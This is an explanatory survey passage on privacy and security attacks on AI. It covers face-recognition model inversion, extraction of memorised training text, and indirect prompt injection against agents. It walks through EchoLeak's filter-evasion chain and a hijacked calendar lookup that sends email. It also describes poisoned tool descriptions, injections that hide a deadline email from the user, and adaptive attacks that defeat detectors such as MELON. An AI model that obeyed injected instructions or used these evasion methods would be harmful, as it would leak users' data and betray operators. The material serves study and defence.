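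*Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) found that the standard classifier accepted 89.04% of a set of FaceScrub reconstructions that did not show the intended person. The classifier accepted only 0.94% of photographs of strangers labelled with random names. The paper concludes that published attacks have overstated leakage, and proposes using a multimodal language model as the judge because it has not learned the same classification task.

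The two findings are compatible, because the standard classifier can overstate leakage from ordinary models and understate it from adversarially trained ones. But the second classifier may also be wrong, since face-feature distance ranks the models differently. Under the strongest attack, this distance was 0.712 for the undefended model and 0.829 for the one with stronger adversarial training, so the undefended model's reconstructions were closer to real pictures of the person. However, this measure also comes from an ordinary network and may favour the same faint patterns. A line-up test with people would be better evidence of what a stranger could learn.

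### Robustness against evasion and privacy

The designers of MID, BiDO and TL-DMI credit their protection to the model holding less information about its training data. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, tested this explanation in three ways:

- They measured how strongly the features depended on the input, using BiDO's own measure. The defences did not reduce it consistently. When they retuned BiDO so that the measure fell sharply in most layers, identification rose from 78.0% to 81.5%.
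- They trained a model on randomly shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise. It learned 99.6% of the labels, but the attack recovered no useful likenesses.
- They deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every training picture. The attack still identified 59.2% of reconstructions, compared with 63.4% for a model of similar accuracy trained on complete pictures.

The shuffled labels are weaker evidence than the deleted pixels. After shuffling, each label covers pictures of many different people, so the attack has no single face to find, but the model may still leak individual records in other ways. When pixels were deleted, the remaining 2.2% evidently contained enough of each face for a generator to fill in the rest.

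Torp and colleagues propose that leakage depends on which features the model uses. If the model recognises people by visible features, an attacker who raises the model's score for a person has to produce an image that shows those features. If it relies on faint patterns, the attacker can raise the score without producing a recognisable face. But a model that relies on faint patterns is easy to fool with small alterations, so privacy should conflict with robustness against evasion.

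They tested this with anti-adversarial training. It alters a picture of one person until the model takes it for another, then labels it as the other person instead of keeping the original label:

*min(θ) E [ L(x, y) + λ · min(‖δ‖ ≤ r) L(x + δ, y′) ]*

Here *y′* is the other person's label, and *λ* sets how strongly the model learns from the faint patterns in *δ*. The researchers trained ten networks and randomly chose half for this treatment. Average identification was 84% for the untreated networks and 6.5% for the treated ones. Because the assignment was random, this difference is good evidence that the treatment reduced leakage. Smith and colleagues regard the treatment as an experimental tool, not a practical defence, but it was the only training method in their FaceScrub tests that their modified attacks barely affected.

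### How strong the connection is

Torp and colleagues first fitted a statistical model to undefended networks and those defended with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI. It predicted leakage from clean accuracy and from robust accuracy at three very small bounds, with a pseudo-R² of about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. A one-point drop in leakage went with a 0.31-point drop in robust accuracy at *r* = 0.0025. At *r* = 0.0005 the estimated drop was 5.4 points, but this estimate is of little use because its 95% confidence interval ran from 2.9 to 58.3.

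The original formula did much worse on other defences and training methods, where its pseudo-R² was 0.317. Smith and colleagues suspected that the attacks were too weak to reveal all the leakage. They fitted the same kind of model to 16 networks and tested it on 32 others.

| Attack and evaluator | Pseudo-R² on the other networks | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, standard classifier | 0.598 | 28.1 |
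| Strongest attack, standard classifier | 0.655 | 20.5 |
| Standard attack, adversarially trained classifier | 0.701 | 16.4 |
| Strongest attack, adversarially trained classifier | 0.740 | 15.6 |

The better fit supports a general connection, but an error of about 16 points is too large for estimating how much a particular model leaks. Some of the improvement may come from the choice of classifier, because an adversarially trained classifier is likely to recognise faces from models trained the same way.

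Robustness and leakage are only loosely connected in individual results. On FaceScrub, the TL-DMI and Trap-MID versions of ResNet-152 had almost the same robust accuracy at all three bounds, yet the strongest attack identified 45.9% of reconstructions from one and 87.3% from the other. MixUp had high leakage even though its robust accuracy was 0% at *r* = 0.0025, so losing robustness does not guarantee privacy.

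The proposed mechanism has some direct support. In adversarially trained models, the gradients that the attacker follows visibly trace the eyes, nose and mouth, and a face generator can follow such gradients. But a measure of how well the gradients matched the generator predicted leakage poorly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.085 on held-out networks.

Almost all of this evidence concerns face recognition models whose weights the attacker has. It does not show that robust models leak more to someone who can only send queries, or that language models have the same conflict.

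### When a system needs both

An office door that recognises faces needs protection from impostors and from attackers who want to reconstruct the staff's faces. How much the conflict between these two defences matters depends on whether the model is robust to begin with. At *r* = 0.0025, less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file, the undefended ResNet-152 had 5.4% robust accuracy on FaceScrub. Such a model has little robustness to lose, so a developer can add TL-DMI or a similar defence without making evasion much easier in practice.

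The choice is harder for a model that needs adversarial training. The weaker form raised robust accuracy at the same bound to 89.1%, but the second classifier identified 97.0% of the strongest attack's reconstructions from that model. Since the two classifiers disagree about whether adversarial training increases leakage, a cautious developer should assume that it does and protect the weights as they would the photographs, by keeping the model on a controlled server instead of in every door. If the weights have to be on devices that an attacker could steal, the developer has to decide whether evasion or model inversion would do more harm.

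### Limiting what the interface reveals

Limits on the interface only affect attackers who have to go through it. The table covers attacks by query.

| Measure | Attacks it can stop | Attacks it only slows |
|---|---|---|
| Returning labels only | Those that calculate directly from scores | Those that search using labels or train a substitute |
| Rounding scores | Those that need very small score differences | Those that can use larger changes |
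| Withholding token probabilities | Those that rank passages by probability | Those that sample many answers |
| Query limits | Those that need more queries than the attacker can ever obtain | Those that can wait or use many accounts |
| Monitoring | Recognisable series, if the operator acts on the alarm | Those spread out or disguised |

Scores can reveal a lot in few queries. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, attacked services that compare a submitted face with an enrolled one, including Amazon Rekognition. These services compare embeddings scaled to length 1, called templates. The attacker submits 100 chosen faces, and each score approximately gives

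*sᵢ ≈ xᵢ · t*

where *xᵢ* is the known template of a submitted face in the attacker's own model, and *t* is the unknown enrolled template. The attacker solves the equations for an estimate of *t* and generates a face from it. On a standard set of photographs, Rekognition accepted 92.8% of the generated faces at a threshold of 99, the setting Amazon recommends for law enforcement. The faces usually did not look like the victims. The attack therefore allows impersonation more than it reveals appearance, and it targets enrolled faces instead of training data.

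Returning only "match" or "no match" stops this calculation but not label-only inversion, and Kim and colleagues note that insiders may still see the raw scores. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla and Chen, 2022) reports better results than a black-box attack that used scores, and results comparable to those of a white-box attack. *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (2022) describes training other models to recover the hidden scores. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (2023) reports beating the best earlier label-only method by more than 15% on every benchmark, with a favourable number of queries. However, Struppek and colleagues noted in 2023 that such attacks had worked only on low-resolution pictures.

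Rounding scores gives less protection than hiding them. Suppose a service rounded the similarity between templates to two decimals, which introduces an error of at most 0.005 per query. If the 100 submitted templates are at right angles to each other, the error in the estimate is at most √100 × 0.005 = 0.05, which is small compared with a template of length 1. Rounding hinders an attacker more when they compare nearly identical pictures, because small differences disappear. The attacker can then make larger changes, but this makes the gradient less precise. These are calculations, not test results, so an operator should measure the effect on the actual service.

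Query limits work well against older attacks on face services, which needed between 4,000 and 300,000 queries per face. Stopping the 100-query attack requires a much tighter limit, and the operator should cap the total queries for each enrolled face across all accounts, as well as the daily rate. At the threshold of 99, the attack's success rate stayed low until about 50 queries. OWASP's *Threats through use*, guidance from a software security non-profit, warns that rate limits do not prevent attacks that need few queries.

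OWASP also advises logging each input with its time and user, and watching for series of inputs that change slightly while the model's confidence rises. Older attacks leave such patterns, but Kim and colleagues choose all their queries in advance and use faces that differ strongly from one another, so a near-duplicate detector would probably miss their attack. An operator might still notice the same 100 faces submitted against several people, unless the attacker varies the set.

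A developer can also change the recognition model so that its templates no longer resemble those of public models. With one such method, the attack's success rate was 0.13%, compared with about 85% to 89% for two similar networks without it. The attacker's own model stayed the same in that test, and a model trained to imitate the defended one might do better.

### Protecting the text in language models

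An attacker who can see token probabilities can measure how strongly a model has memorised a passage without waiting for the model to produce it. Without those probabilities, the attacker has to sample repeatedly, and needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing a passage that has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Withholding probabilities therefore helps protect weakly memorised text, but it does little for text that the model readily repeats, such as the novel that Ahmed and colleagues recovered from commercial models.

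Removing duplicates from the training text reduces memorisation. Developers can find exact copies by comparing hashes, and near-copies by finding documents that share many word sequences. The evidence for this is indirect but fairly strong. In tests by Noor and colleagues, extraction of planted secrets became common only after many repetitions. Removing duplicates also doesn't limit what the model can do with the remaining text, whereas private training reduces the model's abilities.

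Removing duplicate documents from the training data doesn't prevent a model from memorising something that appears once. It can also miss a phone number that appears in the signature of a hundred otherwise different emails, because no two of the emails are copies. Developers should search for personal details separately and remove them before training.

An output filter compares each answer with an index of the training text and blocks any long matching stretch. If the index is complete, this stops exact copying of long passages, whatever the user asks. Text that is translated or has a few words changed can still get through. Blocking shorter matches catches more copying, but also blocks common phrases and legitimate quotations. A phone number is too short for such a filter and needs its own check.

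The filter can reveal what was in the training data. An attacker who suspects a certain document was included can ask the model to repeat a passage from it and see whether the filter blocks the answer. The operator can make a block less informative by also indexing public text that was never in the training set. If the document's presence is itself sensitive, as with a medical record, removing it before training is safer than filtering it afterwards.

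## How agents are led to misuse their tools

A language model that only answers questions can leak what it learned in training, but an agent can also leak or change anything its tools can reach, such as a mailbox or a bank account. An outsider can cause this through indirect prompt injection (which NIST also calls agent hijacking), as in the earlier example of the email assistant.

### One attack from request to harm

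Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, show a complete attack on an assistant that runs on Qwen3-4B, a small open model:

1. The user asks who else is invited to a networking event on 26 May.
2. The model requests a calendar lookup, and the program around it runs the lookup.
3. The calendar entry contains text by the attacker, which poses as an urgent order from an administrator to drop the lookup and email a certain address.
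4. The program adds the entry to the model's input, where only a marker shows that the text came from a tool. The model replies that it has received an instruction and will send the email.
5. The model writes a tool call with the attacker's recipient, subject and message, and the program sends the email.

The attack succeeds at the fourth step, when the model treats data as an instruction. After that, everything works as designed, because the assistant has permission to send email and the call is correctly formed. The email in this test contained only a greeting, but a real attacker could have asked for the user's private messages.

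This user would at least notice that the question about the guests went unanswered. A more careful attacker lets the agent finish its task. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. A fake marketing email contains instructions for the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

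### The conditions for harm

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together make data theft possible: the system has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send data out. If any one of these is missing, an attacker cannot use an injected instruction to steal data.

Other kinds of harm require fewer conditions. To hide the contract email, the attacker needed only untrusted content and a tool that could make changes. If an agent recommends hotels, a planted review can make it always choose the same one. The harm then comes from the answer alone, without any unauthorised tool call. An agent with no private data can therefore still be worth attacking.

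### EchoLeak

The EchoLeak vulnerability (CVE-2025-32711) met all three conditions in a widely used product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files and Teams chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how researchers at Aim Security got data out of Copilot with one email from outside the company.

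To get the email past a Microsoft classifier that screens for injected instructions, the researchers worded it as if for a human reader and never mentioned an AI. They also repeated the instructions under headings on common office topics, such as onboarding and leave, so that a question about any of these topics could lead Copilot's search to retrieve the email and add it to the model's input.

The instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information it could access and put it in a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but it missed links in a less common notation. The researchers used that notation for an image, because browsers load images without a click. Copilot's page accepted images only from approved domains, but one of these hosted a Teams service that would fetch any address it received.

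The researchers demonstrated the whole attack chain in a proof of concept. The attack could leak anything in Copilot's input, including the chat history and retrieved files. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

Aim Security told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft completed the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Customers did not have to do anything. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3. Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw depends mainly on its own checks, because victims would have had little chance of noticing, partly because the email told Copilot never to mention it.

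Willison calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia considers it more serious than earlier attacks, which required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious source or could extract only very limited data. Ordinary code can close gaps such as the missed links, but it is harder to stop an outsider's email from directing a model towards internal files. Ravia expects the same weakness in other assistants that combine email from outsiders with access to internal files.

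### Other routes into the agent

An attacker can also plant instructions in the descriptions that tell the model what each tool does. Many agents get these descriptions from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer $5,000 between two accounts. The agent also has an account backup tool, and the attacker has added a sentence to its description saying that the account details must be emailed to a certain address for verification before any transfer. The model adds this email to its plan and then makes the transfer as requested. It never calls the backup tool, so monitoring that tool's activity would not reveal the attack.

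A tool description is in the model's input at every step, whereas a malicious web page affects the agent only once the agent reads it. An attacker who controls a harmless tool, such as a weather service, can also use its description to reach a sensitive tool. In tests with GPT-4o, Shi and colleagues found that the attacks' success rates stayed relatively high despite existing defences, while the agent still completed most of its users' tasks. But they had poisoned nearly half of the tools, and an attacker with a single server would usually control fewer.

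Memory can carry an injected instruction from one session to the next. Suppose an agent reads a malicious page on Monday and saves a supposed user preference from it. When the agent acts on that preference on Thursday, a filter on incoming content can't catch the page because it is no longer in the input. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a related risk in long conversations, where an injection tells the agent to wait until the user requests something that requires the right tool. A shared document store can similarly expose many users to an injection at once. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack called Phantom, in which one poisoned document was enough to manipulate a model's answers.

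Agents can also pass instructions to each other. Vassilev and colleagues describe an email that tells an assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's address book, which would let it spread like a computer worm. Within a company, a research agent might copy an instruction from a web page into its summary. A payment agent that reads the summary then receives untrusted content without going online.

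Calls that are each permitted can also be harmful in combination. An agent that may read contracts and email suppliers can use the two permissions together to send a contract to a competitor. Sometimes the attacker only has to change one detail of a call the user wanted, such as the account number on a bill. In 17% of the test cases that Debenedetti and colleagues built, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack.

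The wording of the user's request also affects how often attacks succeed. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides requests into three groups: those that specify the action and all its details, those that specify the action but leave the details to a document, and those that leave even the choice of action to the document, as in "do what this email asks". Attacks succeeded much more often in the last group. The agent is supposed to follow instructions from the content there, so it has little basis for rejecting the attacker's.

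### Outside attackers and malicious users

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. A user can also attack the system directly, for example by persuading a medical AI agent to open another patient's records. The victims are then the other patient and the operator, whose rules the agent has broken.

The two attackers require different defences. If the medical assistant can open only the records that its current user may see, a malicious user cannot use it to get records they are not allowed to see. This restriction does not stop an outside attacker from stealing the user's own records through instructions hidden in an email, because the assistant acts with the user's permissions. Screening web pages and emails can help against that attack, but it does not block malicious requests typed into the chat window.

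Tests differ in the same way. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentHarm, which gives agents openly malicious tasks, such as fraud or harassment, and records whether they refuse. A good result on AgentHarm does not show that an agent resists instructions hidden in an email from a stranger.

Agents have also exceeded their authority with no attacker involved.

### How AgentDojo measures vulnerability

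AgentDojo, a widely used test for indirect prompt injection, runs an agent in four simulated environments. Each contains working tools and invented data, with places where an attacker could plausibly insert text. The test combines every user task in an environment with every attacker goal there:

| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Cases | Example of an attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
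| Workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 | Email a security code to the attacker |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 | Send the attacker as much money as possible |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 | |

After each run, ordinary code checks what has changed, for example whether money has left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because the injected text might fool it as well. They report three scores:

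- *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- *Utility under attack* is the share of cases in which it completes the user's task without any harmful side effects.
- *Targeted attack success rate* is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

The scores have to be read together because an agent that cannot use its tools properly will also fail at the attacker's task, which gives it a low attack success rate. In the original tests from 2024, more capable models were easier to attack. The type of task also made a large difference. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, where the attacker controlled much of what the agent read. They never succeeded at one travel goal that required the agent to both book a hotel and email out the user's personal data, although the agent often did one of the two.

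AgentDojo was meant to be extended with new attacks, but many researchers use only the fixed ones that come with it. Ma and colleagues instead had a language model rewrite the injected text based on which versions had worked. A detector that had stopped every fixed attack then let 28.0% through.

Hofer and colleagues also automated the attack and tested it on 80 pairs of user task and attacker goal. A language model that rewrote the injection after each failure succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B, compared with 24.1% for a method that used Qwen3-4B's gradients. GPT-5 was much more robust. The rewriting method succeeded about 5% of the time against it, and 30% when one success in four independent attempts was enough. These two figures cannot come from the same count, because four attempts at 5% could give at most 20%. Attacks developed on the small open models did not work on GPT-5,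 so an attacker would need access to GPT-5 itself to refine them.

### The public competitions

Public competitions also test agents against attacks that people devise. The security company Gray Swan AI ran two large ones with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the first, held in March and April 2025, and Dziemian and colleagues report on the second.

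| | First competition | Second competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Where attacks came from | The user's messages or outside content | Outside content only |
| What counted as success | The agent broke a stated policy | In most scenarios, the agent took a harmful action and its answer concealed it |

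In the first competition, participants got every model to break its rules in every type of scenario. Attacks in the user's messages succeeded 5.7% of the time and attacks through outside content 27.1%. For forbidden actions, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. Participants chose their own methods and targets, so this was not a controlled comparison. Still, the gap is large enough that an operator who tests an agent only through its chat window will probably miss its greater weakness.

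The overall success rates of the two competitions do not show whether agents became safer between them. The first competition's rate was 12.7% per user session. Dividing its successes by all attempts gives about 3.4%, close to the second competition's 3.2%, but the second competition had different scenarios and required concealment.

Attack success rates in the second competition ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents with text-based tools (4.82%), followed by agents that operate a computer screen (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). More capable models were slightly more robust on average, but with only 13 models the difference could easily be due to chance. Robustness seemed to depend more on a model's developer than on its capability.

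The success rates in Dziemian and colleagues' competition are a poor estimate of what a prepared attacker could do. The researchers call them an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call to aim for, while real attackers usually have to guess. But the rates also include every failed experiment by inexperienced participants, whereas a criminal can reuse an attack that already works. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, success rates ranged from 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% for Qwen3 VL.

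A low attack success rate can also hide how many tasks are exposed. Participants found at least one working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the results. For all models, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so participants were not running out of ideas.

Attacks that beat a strong model also tended to work on weaker ones. Attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A defender who tests a strong model only with attacks that beat weak models will therefore overestimate how well it resists attack. One template, which presented the situation as a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

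### Listing an agent's exposure

No competition covers a particular company's combination of tools and data. An operator can map that combination before running any attacks:

1. List every tool and what it can read, change and send. Include channels that nobody regards as tools. In EchoLeak, the data left through an image that the browser loaded.
2. List everything that reaches the model's input, including tool results, tool descriptions, saved memory and messages from other agents. For each source, note who can write to it, directly or through someone else.
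3. Assume that the model obeys any instruction in that source. Write down the worst call that could follow, with details of the attacker's choosing, and then the worst sequence of calls. If the agent has a memory, include later sessions.
4. Mark the everyday tasks in which users let a document decide what the agent does.
5. Rank the results by how much damage they would do and whether anyone could undo it. Repeat the exercise when someone adds a tool or a supplier changes a description.

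For an office assistant that handles email, searches company files, browses the web and pays invoices, the list might begin like this:

| Source | Who can write to it | Worst call or sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | Anyone | Find confidential files and email them to an outsider |
| Invoice | A supplier, or someone posing as one | Pay a large sum into the attacker's account |
| Web page | The site's owner, and often anyone who can post a comment | Open a web address that contains private data |
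| Description of a calendar tool | The tool's developer, or someone who has taken over its server | Email out account details before the next payment |
| Saved memory | Anyone whose text the agent has read before | Any of the above, weeks later |

The most harmful tool call an attacker can trigger depends on everything the agent can do in the session, however harmless the source of the attack seems. Instructions planted in a restaurant review pose little risk to an agent that can only search, but they could lead an agent that also pays bills to empty an account.

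## Making the model resist injected instructions

A list of an agent's worst possible calls assumes that the model follows every instruction it reads. Model-level defences try to make it follow fewer injected instructions. Some prompt or train the agent's own model to ignore instructions in untrusted text, and others use a separate model to detect them. Most are easy to add to an existing agent, but all of them rely on a model that an attacker may be able to manipulate.

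### How the defences work

An instruction hierarchy ranks the developer's instructions first, the user's second, and text returned by tools last. Fine-tuning on conflicts between these sources teaches the model to follow the higher-ranked one. OpenAI has deployed the method in GPT-4o mini. It adds no work per request, but only someone who can train the model can use it.

Spotlighting marks untrusted text, for instance with delimiters, and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on that task. Both add only a few words to the input. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) cites a report by spotlighting's designers that it cut attack success on GPT models from above 50% to below 2%. Microsoft combines spotlighting with a detector called Prompt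 Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

StruQ reserves special tokens to separate the instruction from the data, and the surrounding program deletes those tokens from incoming data so that an attacker cannot forge them. The developer then fine-tunes the model on examples that use these tokens, in which the data contains an injected instruction and the correct answer ignores it.

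SecAlign uses similar examples but gives the model two answers to each. Answer *a* does what the user asked, and answer *b* obeys the injection. Training minimises

*−log [1 / (1 + exp(−β · m))], with m = log(p(a) / p₀(a)) − log(p(b) / p₀(b))*

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives an answer, *p₀* is the probability before this training, and *β* sets how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls as *a* becomes more likely relative to *b*. Meta SecAlign, a successor, applies the idea to a 70-billion-parameter model.

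Detectors check text before the agent acts on it. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small language models fine-tuned to classify text as harmless or malicious. Attention Tracker looks inside the agent's model for signs that its attention has moved from the user's instruction to one in the data. DataSentinel gives a second model a secret key and tells it to repeat the key while ignoring the incoming text. If the second model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed an instruction in the text instead.

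MELON compares the agent's behaviour with and without the user's request. It runs the agent normally and records the tool calls. It then runs the model again on the same tool results, with a neutral request, such as summarising the text, in place of the user's. A call that appears in both runs probably came from the tool results rather than the user's request, so MELON flags it. This roughly doubles the number of model runs. It would also tend to flag legitimate calls when a user asks the agent to do whatever an email says, because the email alone can produce them.

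### Testing with more than one injection

The original tests of StruQ and SecAlign mainly used one injected instruction, which told the model to print a particular word. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, used a much wider range of instructions. One of their two benchmarks combines seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarising, into 4,900 pairs, each with a user's task and an attacker's task. The other has 1,000 pairs of multiple-choice questions. They scored each attack from 0 to 1 by how well the model carried out the attacker's task.

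GPT-4o mini, which is trained with an instruction hierarchy, scored 0.71 and 0.73 on the users' tasks in the two benchmarks. When a hand-written attack planted another task in the data, the model scored 0.68 and 0.75 on the planted task. It did the attacker's task about as well as the user's, so the hierarchy gave practically no protection in this test.

StruQ and SecAlign did better against the same hand-written attack. On the language tasks, the attack scored 0.52 against the undefended Llama model, 0.03 against StruQ and 0.06 against SecAlign. When Jia and colleagues used the model's gradients to choose the words around the injection, the score rose to 0.80 against StruQ and 0.24 against SecAlign.

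The program deletes the exact reserved tokens, so an adaptive version of the attack replaced them with the tokens that the model represents most similarly. The score rose to 1.00 against StruQ and 0.46 against SecAlign, and to 1.00 and 0.88 on the multiple-choice questions. These figures are rough because the gradient attacks used only 50 and 25 pairs, but they are far above the near-zero rates first reported.

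Fine-tuning also made the models worse at ordinary work. The undefended model scored 0.65 on the language tasks, compared with 0.54 for StruQ and 0.48 for SecAlign. A judge model rated StruQ's answers above the original model's only 21.6% of the time, and SecAlign's 36.4%. Later versions may not have this loss. In tests by other researchers, Meta SecAlign completed 73.2% of the user tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 56.7% for Llama 3.3 70B, the model it is based on.

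The detectors' results show why a high AUC can be misleading. PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.92 on the language tasks but flagged 89% of clean inputs. Attention Tracker had an AUC of 1.00 on the multiple-choice questions but missed 69% of attacks because its preset threshold was poorly set. When Jia and colleagues optimised the injected instruction to evade Attention Tracker, the detector missed at least 96% of attacks on both benchmarks.

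### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences for language models, much as studies from 2017 to 2020 had done for image classifiers. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences had shown near-zero attack success in their original evaluations. Ten of them address prompt injection, and the other two address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model produce forbidden content.

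For each defence, the researchers picked the attacks they thought most likely to work:

- In the *search attack*, a language model rewrote the injection after seeing how earlier versions had fared. A second model scored each attempt from 1 to 10. The attack could send up to 800 queries per case.
- In the *reinforcement learning attack*, the attacking model's own weights changed as it learned what worked. Each case had 32 sessions of five attempts.
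- A *gradient attack* served only against one of the jailbreak defences, because such attacks are still unreliable on language models.
- In a *public competition*, more than 500 people attacked agents for $20,000 in prizes.

The search attack also received each detector's verdict and confidence score. It ran on 80 cases from AgentDojo, and a case counted as a success if any query worked. The figures therefore measure how often a persistent attacker eventually gets through and are not comparable with rates per attempt. The first four columns of figures are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

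| Defence | User tasks completed | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries to succeed | Search attack on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75.3% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73.2% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72.2% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39.2% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| Model Armor | 58.8% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
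| MELON | 57.7% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |
| PIGuard | 39.2% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |

Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had almost no effect on the agent's performance on user tasks, but they added almost no protection. Many successful injections presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to finish before it could do the user's, so reminding the model of the user's task did not help. With PIGuard or Protect AI's detector, the agent completed only about half as many user tasks. A later version of PromptGuard than the one Jia and colleagues tested did not disrupt ordinary work, but it missed most of the fixed attacks.

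The search attack succeeded against Meta SecAlign in 96% of cases, compared with 2% for a fixed attack in the designers' tests. It succeeded against StruQ in every case tried. Against DataSentinel, the attack redefined the user's task rather than suppressing the secret key, so the model performed the attacker's task while apparently still following instructions.

MELON runs the model a second time with a neutral request to summarise, and it is easier to defeat when the attacker knows this. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack had a 76% success rate without details of how MELON worked. Given those details, it produced injections that told the model to behave harmlessly if its task was to summarise, and the success rate rose to 95%.

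GPT-5 Mini was the main exception. Attack success rates against it ranged from 47% to 81%, although it resisted 25% of the attacks even without an added defence. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger attack budget would break it too, but they did not test this. PIGuard was the only defence that kept the search attack's success rate well below 90% on all four models tested. Nasr and colleagues left out agents that fix their plan before reading any untrusted text, because most of the attacks could not work against them.

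People were more successful than the search. Together, participants beat all 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search beat 69%. The best participant who tried all 29 beat 75%. Most individual submissions failed, though, and MELON lowered the share that succeeded on five of the six models. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. Spotlighting raised the share on four of the six. Each comparison used a single pair of tasks, so the results may not carry over to other tasks.

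Zhan, Fang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%.

### What developers measure on their own models

Developers have trained their models to resist injections and published the results. Attacks from Gray Swan on Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time at one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred. VentureBeat attributes these figures to coding environments, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes them to a benchmark on which attack success rates reached 92% for rival models.

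If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, about 38% of attacks would succeed within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. The measured rate is close to 38% at ten attempts but far below 99% at a hundred. When the first ten attempts failed, the next ninety succeeded in only about 44% of cases, or roughly a 0.65% chance per attempt. This is probably because some cases are much harder to attack than others, so most of the early successes come from the easy ones.

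The repeated-attempt formula therefore overstates the risk of very long attacks on this model. The average is also a poor predictor of the risk to any one agent. An operator whose agent resembles the cases that were easy to attack faces a risk far above 4.7% per attempt, and can discover this only by testing that agent.

Results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing:

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
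|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% over 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, same benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same benchmark | not given | 20.0% within 15 |
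| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own indirect attacks | 3.77% | not given |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, which also reports that safeguards around the model lowered the rate on the graphical interface from 78.6% to 57.1%. For Opus 4.8, safeguards reduced the coding rate to 2.09%, and VentureBeat reports a rate of 31% for Anthropic's browser agent before safeguards engaged. One model can look almost immune or quite vulnerable, depending on which result a buyer reads. The coding rate rose from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, but the environments and attacks may have differed, so the rise does not show that the newer model is weaker.

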